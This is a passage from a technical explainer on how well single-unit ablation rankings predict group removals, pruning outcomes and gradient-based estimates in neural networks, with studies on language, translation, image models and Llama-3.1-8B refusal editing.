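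This result may not carry over to a small classifier that fits its training data much better than new data. The digit networks of Gutknecht and colleagues classified 99.9 percent of training images correctly but only 95.5 percent of test images. Such a network probably has larger margins on its training data, so the same ablation would flip fewer predictions there and move the probabilities less. The ranking could also change, because some units matter mainly on difficult inputs, and few training inputs would be difficult for this network. A practical compromise is to rank the units on the training set, where sampling error is small, and check on the validation set that the top units still stand out.

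## What does a high rank predict?

A unit's rank is based on the effect of removing that unit alone from one trained network. People mostly use rankings for further decisions, such as which units to remove as a group or study more closely. Researchers have compared rankings with the outcomes of several such decisions and found agreement ranging from good to none.

### Removing the top units together

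The most direct test is to rank units by single ablation and then remove the top ones together. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) did this with recurrent language models with 1,300 hidden units, trained on Italian Wikipedia. The task was to choose the singular or plural form of a verb separated from its subject by another noun, as in "The boys next to the woman know". They zeroed each unit in turn, ranked the units by the loss of accuracy, and then zeroed the top unit, the top two, and so on up to ten.

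In the first network, removing the top unit lowered accuracy from 94 to 75 percent on sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun in between. Only three other units had a clear effect on these sentences. Lakretz and colleagues report these effects in standard deviations, which convert to drops of about 13, 6 and 5 percentage points. They then trained 19 more networks from different seeds. Removing a single unit never lowered accuracy to chance, which is 50 percent. Removing the top two did so on average, and no network required removing more than three.

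The ranking therefore identified the units that the task depended on, but the scores from removing one unit at a time understated the effect of removing several. In the first network, the three largest drops add up to about 37 points, which would leave accuracy at 57 percent, but removing at most three units lowered it to 50 percent. Removing more units lowered the average over the 20 networks to about 10 percent, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Without these units, the networks defaulted to the singular and got most plural subjects wrong, a bias that no single removal had revealed.

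The ranking also applied only to the task that produced it. In an English network the same group studied earlier, removing either of the two most important units impaired agreement between distant words but not between neighboring ones.

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, found an even larger contrast between the top and bottom of a ranking. They trained three translation networks for each language pair on different parts of the data, and ranked each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in the other networks. They assumed that networks trained separately would all develop the neurons that matter most. Zeroing the top 50 neurons, or 2.5 percent, lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on the 100-point BLEU scale, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5 points. Rankings by variance or by distance from the mean shared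 fewer than 10 percent of their top 50 neurons with the correlation ranking, and removing neurons in those orders did less damage.

Dalvi and colleagues' result shows that a small share of a network's units can account for much of its performance, and that one can find many of these units without ablating anything. Since they didn't rank the units by single ablation, their result doesn't show that this method would have found the same ones.

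### Random units from the same layers

Comparing the top of a list with the bottom is a lenient test, because the bottom units may hardly be active. A stricter control, as for clusters of correlated units, is to remove random units, matching the number the top group has in each layer. The layers have to match because removing units from one layer may do more damage than removing them from another, whichever units one picks. If most of the top 50 units are in the first layer and the random ones come from all layers, removing the top units may do more damage only because the first layer is more important.

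Comparing the top group with one random group isn't enough. If the top group were no different from random ones, it would do more damage than all $m$ random groups with probability $1/(m+1)$, so reaching the usual 5 percent level takes 19 random groups.

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, ran this control on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They wanted to make it refuse more harmful requests by zeroing rows of its weight matrices. Setting a row and its bias to zero fixes one output of a layer at zero, which resembles zero ablation of a hidden unit, but they zeroed many rows at once and included rows in attention layers. They looked for rows that pushed the model toward complying with harmful requests more than with similar harmless ones, and avoided rows that mattered for language in general.

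The row scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the units of each layer, working backward. The table compares zeroing the top-scoring rows with zeroing random rows from the same layers, averaged over three draws.

| Type of request | Share of rows zeroed | Refusals with the top rows zeroed | Refusals with random rows zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
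| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult content | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The choice of rows clearly mattered. The unedited model refused 48.8 percent of the hateful requests. Zeroing random rows lowered that rate, while zeroing the chosen rows raised it. There were only three random draws, but even the highest random result for any type of request was far below the result for the chosen rows. With 10 percent of rows zeroed, however, the model lost its ability to solve grade-school math problems.

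However, a high rank didn't make a row indispensable. Eswar and colleagues repeated the search with integrated gradients (IG), which scores a component by averaging slopes along a path between two states of the network. The rows selected with IG also produced refusals, but of all the rows in the top 1 percent of either list, only 3 to 6 percent were in both. They conclude that many different sets of rows can produce the behavior. So a group of top units can pass the random control even when other groups would pass it too.

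Work on neuron-level circuits uses random controls too, as in Yavuz's comparison of 12 selected neurons with 12 random ones.

### Do the top units respond to something recognizable?

One might expect the most influential units to be the ones with the clearest roles, such as a unit that responds only to pictures of dogs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested this by measuring each unit's class selectivity,

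$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all the other classes. For ReLU units, the index runs from 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class to 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They then zeroed each unit and recorded how much the loss on test data rose.

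Selectivity was a poor predictor of importance. In a digit network, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units had hardly any effect. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective feature maps tended to matter less. Selective maps were also no more important in a third network, trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. The results were similar when Morcos and colleagues replaced selectivity with mutual information, which also captures a unit's information about several classes.

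Amjad and colleagues confirmed this for whole networks but found that the sign can change within a layer. They describe it as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds inside each group disappears or reverses in the pooled data. Suppose three units in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and removing them raises the loss by 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14. Three units in a later layer have selectivities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them raises the loss by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The rank correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss is 1 within each layer but −0.54 over all six units.

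In their cumulative ablations of networks with ReLU units, removing a layer's informative or selective neurons first generally did more damage than removing neurons at random. The pattern was weaker with sigmoid units and with batch normalization. It also had exceptions, such as the second layer of the clothing networks, where removing the least selective neurons first did more damage than removing random ones.

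Combining layers in one correlation can't fully explain the CIFAR-10 result, because Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation separately for each layer. The negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Their network used batch normalization and they removed one feature map at a time, so the two studies may describe different conditions. Either way, selectivity is a poor substitute for ablation, and a high rank is not evidence that a unit responds to one class. Selectivity may still matter for the class a unit responds to, as Zhou and colleagues found with their bed and waterfall units.

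A network doesn't necessarily use the information a researcher can read from its units. Dalvi and colleagues trained a classifier, called a probe, to identify each word's part of speech from a translation network's activations, then ranked the neurons by the probe's weights. Zeroing the top neurons in this ranking harmed translation more than zeroing the bottom neurons of the cross-network ranking, but less than zeroing that ranking's top neurons. Knowing a word's part of speech helps with translation, but the neurons that best reveal it aren't the ones translation depends on most.

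The top units can be easy to interpret when the task is narrow. Lakretz and colleagues followed the activity of the highest-ranked unit in each of their 20 networks from the subject to the verb. In 19 networks, this unit stored whether the subject was singular or plural and kept that value past the noun in between. In the one network whose weights they show, the unit's outgoing weights also fitted this role, pushing singular and plural verb forms in opposite directions. Lower-ranked units showed the role less clearly. In the first network, the second unit held the subject's number less reliably, and the third showed no clear pattern of this kind.

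Here the researchers used the ranking to decide where to look, then inferred what the unit did from its recorded activity. Researchers can also check an interpretation by changing the neuron's activation, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* does with the state-capital neuron.

### High scores across a whole network

Morcos and colleagues found that ablation predicts more about networks than about the role of single units. They trained some networks on correct labels and others on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. When they zeroed units in random order, the networks trained on shuffled labels generally lost training accuracy sooner.

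The same was true of networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, the five that did best on new data withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks with 96 combinations of training settings and measured the area under each network's curve of accuracy against number of units removed. This area had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on test data. When the researchers used it to choose among 48 randomly selected combinations, they picked one of the best five 83 percent of the time.

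If removing almost any unit changes many predictions, the network may have memorized part of its training data. But this is a correlation, and making a network robust to ablation doesn't necessarily make it more accurate on new data. The networks that Gutknecht and colleagues trained to work with a missing neuron were about as accurate as ordinary ones. Morcos and colleagues also found that dropout protects a network from ablation only up to the share of units dropped in training. When more units were removed, networks trained on shuffled labels again lost accuracy much faster than those trained on correct labels.

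### Deleting units and retraining

The ablation score measures the effect of deleting a unit and changing nothing else. Most pruning methods retrain the network after deleting units, however, and retraining can repair some kinds of damage much better than others, so the score may not predict how much damage remains.

The section on correlated units describes two identical units, P and Q, with weights of 3 and 1. Removing P changes the probability by 0.251. Suppose that removing a third unit from the same network changes it by only 0.10, but that this unit carries information no other unit has. Before retraining, deleting P does more damage. Retraining can fully compensate for the loss of P by raising Q's weight from 1 to 4, but it can't recover the information lost with the third unit.

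Dalvi and colleagues found that retraining a part-of-speech probe recovered much of the accuracy it lost when neurons were removed. Using all neurons of one translation network, the probe labeled 93.5 percent of English words correctly. Accuracy fell to 69.8 percent when they kept only the 10 percent of neurons with the largest probe weights and zeroed the rest, and to 15.8 percent when they kept only the bottom 10 percent. Retraining the probe on each small set raised accuracy to 89.1 and 80.6 percent, respectively, reducing the difference between the top and bottom neurons from 54 points to 8.5.

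*Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (Feng, Tao and Wang, 2024) tests whether the loss just after pruning predicts accuracy after retraining. Oracle pruning removes the parts of a network whose removal raises the loss least, and many pruning criteria since the late 1980s were designed to approximate it. The later version of the study covers about 37,000 trained models. Its main measure is Kendall's coefficient, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If a low loss predicts high accuracy, the coefficient should be clearly negative.

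The coefficient was negative in a tiny digit network with ten filters or neurons per layer, for which the researchers could try every possible choice of which ones to remove within a layer. It was between −0.60 and −0.76, depending on the layer, when they removed 20 percent of a layer, and between −0.51 and −0.60 when they removed half. The relationship mostly faded at higher ratios, and at 80 percent it reversed in one layer. When they removed half of all three convolutional layers at once, the coefficient was only −0.14.

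The relationship was very weak in larger networks, with coefficients of 0.02 for ResNet56 on CIFAR-10, 0.01 for VGG19 on CIFAR-100, and 0.19 for ResNet18 on ImageNet. It also weakened when Feng and colleagues gave the tiny network harder images or made it wider or deeper.

They also report that 25 percent of the random choices for ResNet56, 37 percent for ResNet18 and 71 percent for VGG19 ended up better than the choice with the lowest loss after pruning. They take the first two figures as a sign that oracle pruning still beats random pruning on those networks. But a choice made at random is equally likely to produce any figure from 0 to 100 percent, so all three could be due to chance.

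There is little evidence on still larger models. For an image transformer, the researchers compared ten ways of removing attention heads, and in 26 of the 45 pairs the version with the lower loss ended up less accurate. For a 3.1-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, they had four pruned versions, whose final scores were all between 76.28 and 76.75.

In the larger networks, the researchers couldn't try every choice of units to remove, so they sampled choices at random, by default removing half of each layer. A random half will almost always include some important units, so the result doesn't rule out that the bottom 5 percent of a ranking would be a good choice, even with retraining. The results for the tiny network also suggest that small removals are easier to predict.

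Feng and colleagues found that a fraction of the full retraining improves the prediction significantly, so a developer who plans to retrain can prune several candidates, retrain each briefly and then compare them. They also accept that choosing by loss works when no retraining follows, as in some methods for compressing language models.

Leavitt and Morcos point out that ablation tests a network whose other units were trained with the ablated unit present. A network trained without that unit might have solved the task just as well in another way. A high rank therefore shows that this network depends on the unit, but not that the task requires it.

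### Estimating the ranking in large models

Testing each hidden unit by removing it would take half a million runs over the validation set for a language model with half a million units. Researchers therefore often estimate the effect of removal from gradients, as Mozer and Smolensky did.

The usual estimate is activation times gradient, the first-order effect from the section on absolute changes, with the output probability $p$ in place of the loss:

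$$h\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial h}$$

If the activation is multiplied by $g$, which goes from 1 in the intact network to 0 under ablation, this is the slope of $p$ with respect to $g$ at $g = 1$. Its mean absolute value over the validation set estimates $D(u)$.

The estimate fails when the probability doesn't follow a nearly straight line between $g = 1$ and $g = 0$. For a unit that feeds a sigmoid output directly and contributes $c$ to the logit, the estimated change is $p(1-p)\,|c|$. The table gives two cases in which removing the unit has exactly the same effect.

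| | Intact logit 4, contribution 4 | Intact logit 0, contribution 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured change in probability | 0.482 | 0.482 |
| Estimate from the slope | 0.071 | 1.000 |
| Estimate with a second-order term | 0.207 | 1.000 |

The first case shows saturation. The sigmoid is almost flat at a logit of 4, so a small change in the unit hardly affects the probability, but removing the unit changes it much more. In the second case, the slope overestimates the effect because the sigmoid is steepest at a logit of 0. A ranking by estimated scores would put the second unit far ahead of the first. Saturation inside the network can cause larger errors. If a unit supplies the whole input of 5 to a later tanh unit, the slope predicts that removing it will lower the tanh unit's output by 0.0009, but the actual drop is 0.9999.

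In large image networks, the estimate works much better than these examples suggest, probably because each filter is a small part of the network. Molchanov and colleagues reported rank correlations above 0.93 in such networks in 2019, using multipliers of this kind and the squared estimated change in loss. A similar estimate did poorly in the five-neuron layers that Gutknecht and colleagues studied.

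Molchanov and colleagues also compared the methods by pruning a small CIFAR-10 network without retraining it. Measuring the effect of each removal directly worked best, the second-order estimate was nearly as good, and the estimate from the slope alone was slightly worse. The second-order estimate requires the curvature of the loss, which took too much memory for their ImageNet networks. They found that a filter's contribution changes as others are removed, so they usually removed only about 2 percent of the original filters before estimating again.

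IG reduces the problem of saturation by measuring the slope at several points. Averaging the slope over all values of $g$ from 1 to 0 for a single unit gives exactly the ablation effect, 0.482 in both cases in the table. But that would again require separate runs for every unit. IG normally changes all the components together and divides the total effect among them, so its scores needn't match the effect of removing one unit alone.

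A practical compromise is to estimate every unit's score and then ablate the top few hundred units one at a time. This corrects the ranks of units that the estimate placed too high. It misses saturated units whose estimated scores were too low to reach the top few hundred, so it makes sense to also ablate a random sample from lower down the list.

### Stable rankings that pick the wrong units

Researchers who can't ablate every unit sometimes judge a ranking by its stability, or how little it changes when computed from other data. Eswar and colleagues tested whether stability indicates a good ranking. They ranked the rows of Llama-3.1-8B using 8 texts and again using 128, which included the first 8. For each ranking, they measured the model's perplexity after zeroing the lowest-ranked 30 percent of rows and, separately, the highest-ranked 30 percent. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally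 likely next words that would make prediction as uncertain as the model's is, so lower is better.

| Ranking method | Rank correlation, 8 and 128 texts | Perplexity without the lowest rows | Perplexity without the highest rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size times typical input | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Average size of activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| IG | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1,400,000 |
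| LRP and IG combined | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1,540,000 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830.4 | 8,320,000 |

The two most stable rankings were also the worst, and removing the rows they rated least important destroyed the model's performance. These rankings hardly change with more data because a few texts are enough to estimate a row's average activation accurately, but average activation doesn't determine a row's importance. In the refusal experiment, the same method was meant to raise the refusal rate for hateful requests but lowered it from 48.8 to 12.4 percent.

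Eswar and colleagues combine the last two columns into a validity gap, which is the perplexity after removing the highest-ranked rows minus the perplexity after removing the lowest-ranked. The gap can mislead, because a model with a perplexity of 900,000 is as useless as one with 8 million. LRP has by far the largest gap, yet removing its lowest-ranked rows did more than eight times the damage of removing IG's. The damage from removing the lowest-ranked rows is a better guide to which rows can be removed safely.

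The control with matching layers also weakens the case for LRP. Zeroing random rows in the same layers as LRP's lowest-ranked rows gave a perplexity of 459, better than the 830.4 from zeroing the rows LRP chose. In this test, LRP seems to have found layers where some rows could be removed, but not the right rows within them. The same control for IG gave 1,301, compared with 97.8 for the rows IG chose, so IG did identify particular rows. The paper stresses that both controls did worse than the combined ranking and doesn't discuss the comparison with LRP alone.

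These results concern estimated scores. A ranking by measured ablation can't be wrong in this way about single removals, because it measures them directly. But bootstrap intervals and agreement between two halves of a validation set also measure stability. They show whether similar data would give a similar ranking, not whether the lowest-ranked units are safe to delete together.

Removing only the rows that both LRP and IG placed in the lowest 30 percent did the least damage, leaving a perplexity of 10.7, probably in part because it removed fewer rows. With the full 30 percent removed, even the combined ranking left the model averaging only 39.2 percent accuracy on eight standard tests. Models that had lost the ability to do the tests scored about 28 percent.
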